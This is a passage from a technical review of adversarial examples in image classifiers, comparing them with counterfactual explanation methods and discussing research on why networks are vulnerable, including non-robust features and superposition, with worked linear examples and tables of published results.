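The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises distance from the original image. Unlike training, this search adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed.

1. Start from a random $x'$ and minimise the sum with a small $\lambda$.
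2. Raise $\lambda$ and minimise again, until the output is close enough to $y'$.
3. Repeat from other random starting points and keep the best solution. The others can serve as additional explanations.

The result depends heavily on the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature $k$ from its own median in the data. A change to a feature that varies widely therefore costs little. Adding up absolute changes also tends to favour solutions that alter only a few features.

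They showed how the choice of distance affects the result, using a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. For one white student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, they asked what would lower the prediction to the average. With squared straight-line distance, the answer included a race of 0.9. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the nearest solution had a grade average of −1.6. The search returned values a student could have, a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1, only after they also rescaled each feature by its spread.

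Their preferred distance cannot be applied directly to images because it divides by each pixel's median absolute deviation, which is zero for any pixel that is black in more than half of the training images.

### A nearest counterfactual that nobody can see

A linear classifier illustrates the problem with images. Suppose its input is a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values between 0 and 1. The margin for "cat" over "dog" is a weighted sum of these values plus a constant, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. For one photograph of a cat, the margin is 1.

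Moving every value by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight lowers the margin by $150{,}528\times 0.01\times\epsilon$, or about $1{,}505\,\epsilon$. The label changes once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.00066, or about 0.17 on the 0–255 scale. This is about 1/47 of the standard budget of 8/255 and too small for a person to see.

The search by Wachter and colleagues finds this same image. With squared straight-line distance and a target margin of −0.1, the margin is 0.34 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and −0.03 when $\lambda$ is 1. At $\lambda$ = 1, the label therefore becomes "dog", and every value has moved by about 0.17 levels. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so saving the image would erase the change. An attacker could avoid this by moving about 25,500 of the values, a sixth of the total, by one level each.

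Measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes does not solve the problem. Each unit of change lowers the margin by 0.01, so the changes must add up to 100 however the search divides them. The search could change all the values imperceptibly, or move 100 values from one end of the brightness range to the other. The second solution would be visible as scattered coloured specks, but a person would learn nothing about cats or dogs from them.

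### What separates the two?

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but gave two reasons why such perturbations make poor explanations. First, attacks use unsuitable distance measures, which spread small changes over many variables. Second, the resulting images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could characterise that space better.

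Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. They counter the first with attacks that change a single pixel, which are sparse and visible but explain nothing. They also point out, against the second, that some adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs them with a poor camera, so such images can exist in the world.

Browne and Swift regard the two problems as formally equivalent and locate the difference in what the inputs mean to a reader. A loan applicant understands income, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. They therefore propose counterfactuals about internal units whose meaning people know. In their hypothetical example, a network labels an image "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, and it would have output "car" at 0.87. This counterfactual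 describes an intervention on an activation, so it has the problems described in the previous section. There may be no image that produces that value with everything else unchanged, and many neurons have no single meaning, such as one Browne and Swift cite that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

In the linear case, their account correctly predicts that a list of pixel changes explains nothing. But an explanation has to be short as well as use meaningful inputs. If the 150,528 values were facts about a loan applicant, an explanation that changed each of them by a fraction of a percent would be just as useless.

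Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ by definition. Imagine a classifier that is always right. It has counterfactuals, because for any image of a 3 there is a nearest image that it labels 9. It has no adversarial examples, because it never makes a mistake. Freiesleben therefore defines three terms:

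- An *alternative* to $x$ is any input that the model labels differently.
- A *counterfactual* is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from $x$.
- An *adversarial* is an alternative within a distance $\epsilon$ that the model labels incorrectly.

The definitions differ in how they relate to the true label and in how strictly they require closeness to the original. An attacker can use any misleading image that is close enough. A counterfactual has to be the closest because extra changes would look like causes. For example, if a counterfactual loan application raised the salary and also changed the gender, the applicant might conclude that gender mattered even if the model ignored it.

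Applied to the linear classifier, the definitions sort altered images as follows:

| Original image and label | Alteration | New label | Freiesleben's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, labelled "cat" | 0.17 levels per value | "dog" | Counterfactual and adversarial |
| Cat, labelled "cat" | 8 levels per value | "dog" | Adversarial only |
| Dog, labelled "cat" with a margin of 1 | 0.17 levels per value | "dog" | Counterfactual only |
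| Cat, labelled "cat" | Redrawn as a dog | "dog" | Neither, only an alternative |

The definitions are consistent, but they do not identify which images are explanatory. The third row contains the same kind of invisible noise as the first and is no more informative, although it corrects the label. A person would learn most from the image in the last row, but it fails the closeness test because a redrawn animal is far from the original in pixel distance. It could count as a counterfactual only under a distance that matches human judgement. Freiesleben leaves open whether such a distance would produce fewer adversarial examples.

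Freiesleben requires a counterfactual *explanation* to present the counterfactual in a form people can understand, which excludes invisible noise. This condition restores much of Browne and Swift's point about meaning, but meaning alone does not separate explanations from attacks. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The change is easy to understand, and it both deceives the model and reveals that its decision depends, absurdly, on the number of pets.

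Freiesleben also explains why the search so often finds errors in images. Photographs of different classes lie far apart, and the training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. The nearest image with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, where the classifier is unreliable.

### When the two searches return the same answer

The overlap extends to the algorithms. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the method of Wachter and colleagues with two attacks. One is the Carlini–Wagner attack. The other is DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest point where the label would change. For a score $f$ with gradient $w$, that step is

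$$\delta=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w .$$

In the linear example, $f(x)=1$ and $\|w\|^2=15.05$, so each value moves by 0.00066. The counterfactual search gives

$$\delta=\frac{s-f(x)}{\|w\|^2+\lambda}\,w,$$

where $s$ is the target score and $\lambda$ now multiplies the distance instead of the error. With a target of zero, the two results become identical as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. The Carlini–Wagner perturbation points in the same direction, and a constant in the attack sets its length.

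Pawelczyk and colleagues state that the methods coincide at $\lambda=\|w\|^2/(\|w\|^2-1)$, but this does not follow from their formula. In the example, $\lambda$ is then 1.07, which leaves a margin of 0.066, so the label stays "cat".

They also derive upper bounds on the distance between the counterfactual and the adversarial example. For DeepFool, with $\lambda=1$ and L2 distance, the bound in the linear example is 3.6, while the true distance is 0.016 and the whole perturbation is 0.26 long. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the two solutions converge, but the bound grows without limit. The bound is therefore valid but gives almost no information about how similar the methods are in this case.

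Their experiments are more informative. For each method, they ranked the features by how much it changed them, then correlated the rankings across methods. The table gives the average correlations for neural networks on two datasets: COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, and Adult, which contains census data for predicting income. The latent-space methods, in the last row and in the columns marked "latent", alter the compressed code of a generative model instead of the features themselves.

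| Attack | Wachter's search, COMPAS | Latent counterfactuals, COMPAS | Wachter's search, Adult | Latent counterfactuals, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Latent-space attack | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The results depended on the space each method searched, not on whether it was designed to explain or to deceive. The near-perfect agreement in the last row is unsurprising, because Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two latent-space methods have the same objective when they share a generative model and may change every feature. The study did not test images, and its datasets have far fewer inputs than a photograph. But the proof also applies to images, so using a generative model does not by itself turn an attack into an explanation.

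### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, ask why the smallest change that stops a classifier from outputting "bird" does not alter the bird. One possible reason is the one from the linear case, that many tiny changes add up. Another is that a small change can grow at every layer as it passes through the network. To block the second route, they add a penalty on changes to the network's internal activations:

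$$\big(M(x')-T\big)^2+\lambda'\sum_{l\in L}\big\|C^{(l)}(x')-C^{(l)}(x)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\|x'-x\|^2 .$$

Here $M$ is the margin of the original class, $T$ is a negative target, and $C^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$. For ImageNet, they set $T=-2$, $\lambda'=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=1$ in their experiments. To get a saliency map, they minimise this sum, square the change at each pixel, average over the three colours and usually blur the result. The middle term, called a perceptual distance, measures the response of the classifier being explained, not human perception.

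The penalty concentrated the changes on the object. The table compares the method with the penalty to the same method without it and to Grad-CAM. Localisation error is the share of images where a box drawn around the salient area does not match the object. The deletion and insertion scores work much as they do in the tests of ReX. In the pointing test, a method succeeds if its highest-ranked point lies on the object.

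| | Localisation error | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 81.2% |
| With the penalty | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 85.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 86.6% |

The deletion and insertion scores in the first two rows are for maps without blurring. With the penalty, blurring raised the insertion score to as much as 0.63 but worsened the deletion score to 0.12. The localisation result may slightly overstate performance, because Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to penalise using the first 1,000 of the 2,000 test images.

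A map also scores well on localisation and pointing if it matches the object, whether or not the classifier relies on that object. Xiao and colleagues showed that classifiers often rely on backgrounds, and a faithful map of such a classifier would score badly on both tests. The improvement in deletion and insertion is better evidence, because these measure the classifier's response.

Even with the penalty, the changes remained invisible to people. This makes the method a poor source of counterfactual images but a useful experiment on vulnerability. If growth through the layers were the only reason for adversarial examples, blocking it should have made the changes visible. Elliott and colleagues conclude that both explanations are partly correct. Comparing the size of the smallest successful perturbation with and without the penalty would help estimate how much each contributes.

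### Searching a generative model's latent space

A generative model can make the changes visible by restricting the search to images it can produce. It turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Changing the code of a face might alter the smile or the hair, but no code produces most patterns of pixel noise.

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) presents a method called Counterfactual Attacks. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ finds a code for an image, and a generator $\mathcal{G}$ turns the code back into an image. The attack is run on the code instead of the pixels.

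1. Encode the image as $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$.
2. Generate $\mathcal{G}(z)$ and compute how the classifier's score changes with the code.
3. Update the code, $z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z f(\mathcal{G}(z))$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Stop when the score reaches the target, and output $\mathcal{G}(z)$.

The search has no distance penalty to tune, and any image it returns has reached the target score. Goldwasser and Hooker note that earlier methods based on generative models, including the 2022 diffusion method by Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, do not guarantee this.

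On MNIST, the codes had 64 numbers and the classifier had 97% accuracy. The classifier had labelled one 6 as a 0, but labelled it a 6 once the search had lengthened the stroke at its top left. A 4 became a 9 when its left arm grew longer and curled over. Unlike pixel noise, these changes suggest which strokes the classifier uses.

They also tested four classifiers of celebrity faces, for smiling, youth, attractiveness and gender, whose accuracy ranged from 80% to 91%. To describe each counterfactual in words, they trained simple models to predict labelled attributes, such as lipstick or glasses, from the code. The score for attribute $a$ is the change in its prediction,

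$$\phi_a=\frac{g_a(x')-g_a(x)}{\text{range of } a}.$$

If the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, lipstick scores −0.7. On average across 100 faces, make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the attributes that moved the classifiers' predictions towards "young", "attractive" and "female".

These scores measure changes in the image, some of which may not have contributed to the change in label. A generator learns which features occur together. If lipstick and other make-up usually appear together in its training faces, a step that removes one may remove both, even if the classifier responds only to lipstick. Because the search does not look for the nearest alternative, such irrelevant changes can remain in the final image, which is the problem Freiesleben describes in the loan example. Editing one attribute at a time and running the classifier on each result would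 show which attributes affect the label.

The scores can also miss a change altogether. In one counterfactual for the gender classifier, the hair became noticeably shorter, but the explanation left this out because the labels did not include hair length. The image can also change before the search begins. Goldwasser and Hooker show faces whose profile, eyes or hair changed when the generative model encoded and regenerated them. The fair comparison is therefore between the counterfactual and the regenerated image, after checking that the classifier gives the regenerated image the original label.

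### Holding spurious features fixed

Some methods also control which features may change. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, want counterfactuals to leave alone any feature that is correlated with the label but does not determine it. For a traffic sign, they would change the content and keep the shape. Their method, CECAS, works as follows:

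1. Train an autoencoder on the classifier's internal features to separate causal factors from spurious ones.
2. Train a second classifier to predict the label from the spurious factors alone.
3. Run PGD towards the target class, with a penalty $L_S$ if the second classifier's output moves away from its output on the original image.
4. At each step, add random noise to the image and remove it with a diffusion model before computing the loss. This filters out fine adversarial patterns.
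5. Make a mask of the areas that need to change, and use inpainting to preserve the details of the original elsewhere.

With $y'$ as the target class, each PGD step is

$$x_{\tau+1}=\Pi\Big(x_\tau-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_\tau),y')+\nabla_x L_S\big)\Big).$$

It subtracts the gradient to lower the loss for the target class, whereas the PGD attack described earlier raises the loss for the correct class.

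Qiao and colleagues report that their method balances four goals better than earlier methods: changing the label, staying close to the original, altering few features and looking realistic. A counterfactual can meet all four without showing what the classifier normally relies on. They acknowledge that the classifier may use the spurious factors, but hold them fixed because changing them rarely gives people a useful explanation.

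That choice can hide the main cause of a prediction. Suppose the margin for "stop" is $4s+c-2.5$, where $s$ measures the sign's shape and $c$ its content, and both are 1 on the original image. The margin is 2.5. Removing the shape lowers it to −1.5 and changes the label, but removing the content lowers it only to 1.5. With the shape held fixed, the search must push $c$ below −1.5, so it will either fail or produce an exaggerated change to the content. Someone looking at the result would conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the sign's content, when it mostly responds to the shape.

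Wachter and colleagues make a similar point about race in automated decisions. If a nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depends on race, but if it leaves race unchanged, race may still have mattered. An unchanged feature is even weaker evidence of irrelevance when the method prevented that feature from changing.

The search optimises the classifier and the diffusion filter together, so it explains the combined system, which is probably harder to fool with fine noise than the classifier alone. Running the classifier on the final image without the filter is a necessary check.

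### Borrowing regions or another model's gradients

Qiao and colleagues also describe methods that need no generative model. Some, such as a 2019 method by Goyal and colleagues, take a second photograph that the classifier assigns to another class, find the regions that distinguish it from the first, and copy those regions into the first. All the content comes from real photographs, although the combination may look unnatural.

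In the linear case, suppose a photograph of a dog has a margin of −1 for "cat", and each of 49 regions contributes equally to the difference in margin between the two photographs. The researcher would have to copy 25 regions from the dog photograph into the cat photograph to change the label. In a real classifier, one region might be enough. If copying a dog's ear changes "cat" to "dog", the cause could be the ear's shape, a faint texture copied with it, or the seam around the patch. Repeating the test with ears from many dogs, and with control patches from other cats, would help distinguish these possibilities.

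Other methods use the gradients of robust models. Elliott and colleagues cite research suggesting that these gradients match what people see better than ordinary networks' gradients do. Altering a robust model's label requires a larger change to the image, so following the model's gradient can produce recognisable features.

Such an image explains the robust model, which may rely on different features from the ordinary one. A researcher could use the robust model only to guide the search, then test the result on the ordinary classifier to see whether it also responds to the visible change. But the robust model would steer the search away from the fine patterns that only the ordinary classifier is sensitive to, and attacks exploit those patterns.

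### What realistic changes can hide

All the methods that produce visible changes restrict the search, and the restriction can hide the weakness that an attack uses. The linear classifier shows that it can hide the weakness completely. Suppose this classifier has 388 more positive weights than negative ones, a typical imbalance if the signs are random, and the generative model can only lighten or darken a photograph uniformly. A second classifier responds only to overall brightness. It puts the same small weight on every value and has a constant that gives it the same margin of 1 on the cat photograph.

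| | Classifier with mixed weights | Brightness classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each value | 0.01 or −0.01 | 0.0000258 |
| Uniform darkening that changes the label | 66 levels | 66 levels |
| Smallest change per value in an unrestricted attack | 0.17 levels | 66 levels |

The generative model produces the same counterfactual image for both classifiers, a copy of the photograph that is 66 levels darker. The image correctly shows that darkening changes the label in each case. But it doesn't show that one classifier fails under a change of 0.17 levels while the other withstands any change smaller than 66.

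A better generative model could make many more kinds of change, but the problem would remain for any pattern it cannot produce. Dividing the size of the smallest realistic change by the size of the smallest unrestricted change would reveal the problem. In this example, the ratio is about 388 for the first classifier and 1 for the second. On real networks, both sizes would be estimates, and the ratio would depend on the generative model and the distance measure.

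A realistic image can contain a small adversarial pattern as well as a visible change. Suppose a generator darkens the cat photograph by 30 levels and adds a pattern of 0.1 levels that matches the first classifier's weights. The darkening lowers the margin by 0.46 and the pattern lowers it by 0.59, so together they change the label. A person would see only a darker photograph and attribute the new label to the darkening, although the invisible pattern lowered the margin more.

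The researcher can catch this mistake by making the visible change in another way. Darkening the original photograph by 30 levels with ordinary editing software leaves the margin at 0.54 and the label at "cat", so the generated image must contain something else that affects the classifier. The researcher can subtract the edited photograph from the generated one to isolate the pattern, then add that pattern to the original to measure its effect. For a change such as a new hairstyle, the edited and generated images would also differ in many visible details, so the researcher would need several independent edits to test whether the visible change alone reliably changes the label.

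## Changing training data or representation size to test causes of vulnerability

Swapping activations and searching for counterfactual images both show where a trained network fails. To test why networks become vulnerable, researchers change the training images or the number of dimensions in which the network has to store its classes, then attack the resulting network.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

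Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks often exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if its sign tends to match the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted perturbation:

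$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on unmodified images but not under attack. Suppose $y f(x)$ averages 0.9 for the presence of a snout and 0.6 for a faint fur texture. If an attack can lower the snout's average by 0.2, to 0.7, the snout still predicts the label. If it can lower the texture's average by 1.1, to −0.5, the texture then predicts the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because both improve accuracy.

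### A dataset that makes ordinary training more robust

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. Adversarially train a network, and let $g(x)$ be its activations just before the final layer.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, pick another training image at random.
3. Alter the second image over 1,000 gradient steps to minimise $\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$, where $x_r$ is the altered image.
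4. Store $x_r$ with the label $y$.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way and test it on the original test set.

The random starting image is unrelated to the label $y$, so any pattern in it that the robust model does not use should remain after step 3 without predicting the label. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way, using an ordinary model instead of the robust one. The budgets in the table are L2 norms.

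| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked, budget 0.25 | Attacked, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The control gave no robustness, so the gain comes from the robust model rather than the image-altering procedure. Running PGD for up to 2,500 steps lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points, so a weak attack probably doesn't explain the gain either.

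This experiment is a real manipulation because only the data changed, while the training method stayed ordinary. But the new data came from a network that had already gone through adversarial training, so the data may pass on other aspects of that network's behaviour along with its choice of features. The benefit may also depend on the kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on robust features with self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Those networks were largely non-robust under AutoAttack.

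### Training on images with the wrong labels

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to alter every training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then replaced the image's correct label with that class. The L2 budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.5. In one version the target was random, and in the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat image was labeled "deer". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary test images, scoring it against their true labels.

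| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Every image in the next-class dataset looks mislabeled to a person. A network that learned from the visible content would classify an ordinary cat as a deer, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The new network reached 43.7%, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

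A control experiment supports this. When Ilyas and colleagues built the next-class dataset by attacking a robust model, a network trained on it predicted the true class for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. When they attacked an ordinary model instead, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2%.

The experiment shows that the perturbations contain useful patterns, but does not show how much of the original network's error those patterns caused. A perturbation could combine a useful pattern with an accidental one that causes most of the error.

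### Leaked features and attacks that carry none

The random-target result may have a simpler explanation. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) points out that random labels are unrelated to an image's visible content, so even a slight change to a robust feature creates a correlation that a new network can learn. He took ten features from a robust linear model and trained a classifier on those features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-target dataset and 6.8% when trained on the next-class dataset, where chance accuracy is 10%.

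Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. With the 10% expected from guessing subtracted from both 23.5% and 63.3%, leakage accounts for at least 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter. The objection does not apply to the next-class result, because the robust features there indicate the wrong class.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that carry almost no useful features. He trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for perturbations that fool one network $f$ while the others, $f_i$, keep the correct answer. With $t$ as the target class, his attack minimises

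$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,x,y).$$

He then repeated the next-class experiment with these attacks. The last two columns give the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images, scored first against the true class and then against the next class.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
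| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Some adversarial examples are therefore accidents of one network. Ilyas and his co-authors accept this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing accidental flaws would not remove those. They also cite the 43.7% against 16.2% result as evidence that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones. Nakkiran's L-infinity PGD result shows the reverse, 23.7% against 40.4%, so the preference depends on the attack.

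Nakkiran also constructed a task whose data have no fragile features. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier resists changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet18 had learned 10,000 of these images almost perfectly, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on nearly every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. To fit a wrongly labelled white image surrounded by correctly labelled ones, a network has to change its prediction over a tiny distance.

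*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) varied the share of wrong training labels and found that fitting them increased ordinary test error, and adversarial error even more.

In another reply in the 2019 exchange, Eric Wallace suggested that the relabelled images simply transfer the old network's knowledge to the new one, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the new network can have a different architecture, so it can't be copying weights. They agreed that it copies features, but argued that this would not produce good test accuracy unless the features were useful.

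Li and colleagues found that non-robust features helped little in contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models, which are all forms of self-supervised learning. They call the features shortcuts tied to one way of training. This narrows the original claim that the features are useful, but the shortcuts do work when models learn from labels, as most image classifiers do.

### The argmax task

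The experiments on data don't explain how a network turns a small change in many pixels into a large change in its margin. Stevinson and colleagues propose that superposition, the storage of features in overlapping directions, can cause this amplification through the interference described earlier. A layer with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles, so any additional features must overlap with others.

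The test uses an artificial task with $k$ classes. The input has $k$ blocks of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and each block holds the evidence for one class. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A researcher can therefore recompute the correct label after an attack, which is impossible for photographs. An attack counts as successful only if the network's answer changes and the correct class does not.

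The network has two linear steps,

$$h=W_e x,\qquad z=W_d h,$$

where $h$ has only $m$ dimensions. This narrow layer is the bottleneck. When $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions have to overlap. The networks still classify more than 95% of ordinary inputs correctly.

Proposition 1 gives the most effective attack from class $s$ to class $t$ under an L2 budget $\varepsilon$. Let $w_c$ be the row of $W_d$ that computes the logit of class $c$. The best perturbation points in the direction

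$$g=W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $h$ by $W_e\delta$, so it changes the margin $z_t-z_s$ by $(w_t-w_s)^{\top}W_e\delta=g^{\top}\delta$.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g^{\top}\delta\le\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.
3. The two sides are equal when $\delta=\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, so no other permitted perturbation does better.

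The attack changes each input $i$ in proportion to $v_i\cdot(w_t-w_s)$, where $v_i$ is the column of $W_e$ for that input. It therefore also changes inputs for a third class whenever their $v_i$ is not orthogonal to $w_t-w_s$.

### Four classes in two dimensions

Suppose there are four classes, each with one input coordinate, and the network uses the same vectors to encode the input and to score the classes. In two dimensions, the vectors can be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The vectors for classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, as do those for classes 2 and 4, and all other pairs are at right angles. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, $w_2-w_1=(-1,1)$, and its dot products with the four vectors are −1, 1, 1 and −1. In four dimensions, every class can have its own axis. The input $(1,0,0,0)$ gives class 1 a margin of 1 over class 2 in both networks.

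| | Two dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the best attack | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Length of $g$ | 2 | 1.41 |
| L2 change that brings the margin to zero | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Input at that point | (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| Correct class at that point | Still class 1 | Tie between 1 and 2 |

With a two-dimensional representation, the network is close to predicting class 2 even though there is still three times as much evidence for class 1 as for class 2. The attack adds evidence for class 3, which cancels the evidence for class 1, and removes evidence for class 4, which was suppressing class 2. With a four-dimensional representation, the prediction can't change from class 1 to class 2 until the correct class also changes from 1 to 2.

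The real task does not allow negative evidence. If the fourth input has to stay at zero, the two-dimensional attack needs a change of 0.58, still less than 0.71.

The arrangement of the class vectors matters as well as the number of dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, where the first two vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the third vector lies halfway between them, an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the third class's input. If the third vector points along $(1,-1)$ instead, the attack changes that class's input more than any other.

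### Manipulating superposition

The strongest evidence comes from changing the bottleneck and repeating the attack. With as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. They then added classes without widening the bottleneck and measured accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.2:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
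| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The losses with one class per dimension could occur even without adversarial examples, because the network may have been wrong before the attack or the attack may have changed the correct class. Adding classes could also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to overlap. But robustness was higher with ten classes in five dimensions (87.2%) than with four classes in two (75.8%), so the number of classes alone can't explain the pattern.

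A second result shows only that the attacks match a prediction. Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to compare the perturbations PGD found with the direction Proposition 1 predicts. The similarity averaged 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. It was zero for random directions.

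In a linear network, the direction in Proposition 1 is the gradient of the margin, and PGD follows gradients, so the two would agree closely even without superposition. These figures therefore confirm only that PGD finds nearly the best attack. The evidence that overlap makes this attack effective comes from the changes to the bottleneck. Attacks that do not use the network's gradients agreed less well with the direction in Proposition 1. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.79 for an attack that estimates gradients from small trial changes and 0.55 for the Square attack.

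Results from simple tasks can also be misleading. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a two-class problem in which a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy after training on data that are almost entirely mislabelled, but nothing similar happens on CIFAR-10.

### Why attacks transfer between models

An attack built for one network often fools a separately trained one. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to both networks learning the same non-robust features from similar data. They trained five architectures on the next-class dataset made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's attacks more often fooled the architectures that reached higher test accuracy. This fits the explanation, but it is a correlation across five architectures.

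Nakkiran's attacks fit it too, since they did not transfer and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. But his method penalises any perturbation that affects the ten other networks, so it was likely to remove both transferability and usefulness for training at once.

Stevinson and colleagues attribute transfer to similar arrangements of the class vectors. If a second network is a rotated copy of the first, with $W_e'=QW_e$ and $w_c'=Qw_c$ for a rotation $Q$, the best attack is identical, because $Q^{\top}Q=I$ and therefore

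$$(QW_e)^{\top}(Qw_t-Qw_s)=W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

They tested the idea by changing which inputs tend to be active together in the training data. For each condition, they compared 45 pairs of networks trained from different random starts. The similarity scores below are for six classes in two dimensions.

| Training inputs | Similarity of the arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
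| Active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Correlated in a ring across all classes | 0.92 | 98% |

Manipulating the data in this way changes transfer substantially, but this doesn't prove that the arrangement alone is responsible. The correlated inputs may also lie closer to the point where a label changes, which would make any attack transfer more easily. Testing all the networks on the same inputs would help to rule this out.

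The two explanations can both be true, since shared data may produce shared arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues found that vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes in much the same way each time, but models first trained on ImageNet placed them in a different order on each run. These models could be used to test their explanation on photographs. If the arrangement of classes in the final layer governs transfer, attacks should transfer less well between the models first trained on ImageNet than between those trained from scratch.

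### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues put the same kind of bottleneck before the final layer of image classifiers. They used vision transformers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes), and a ResNet-50 for STL-10, which has ten classes and few labelled images.

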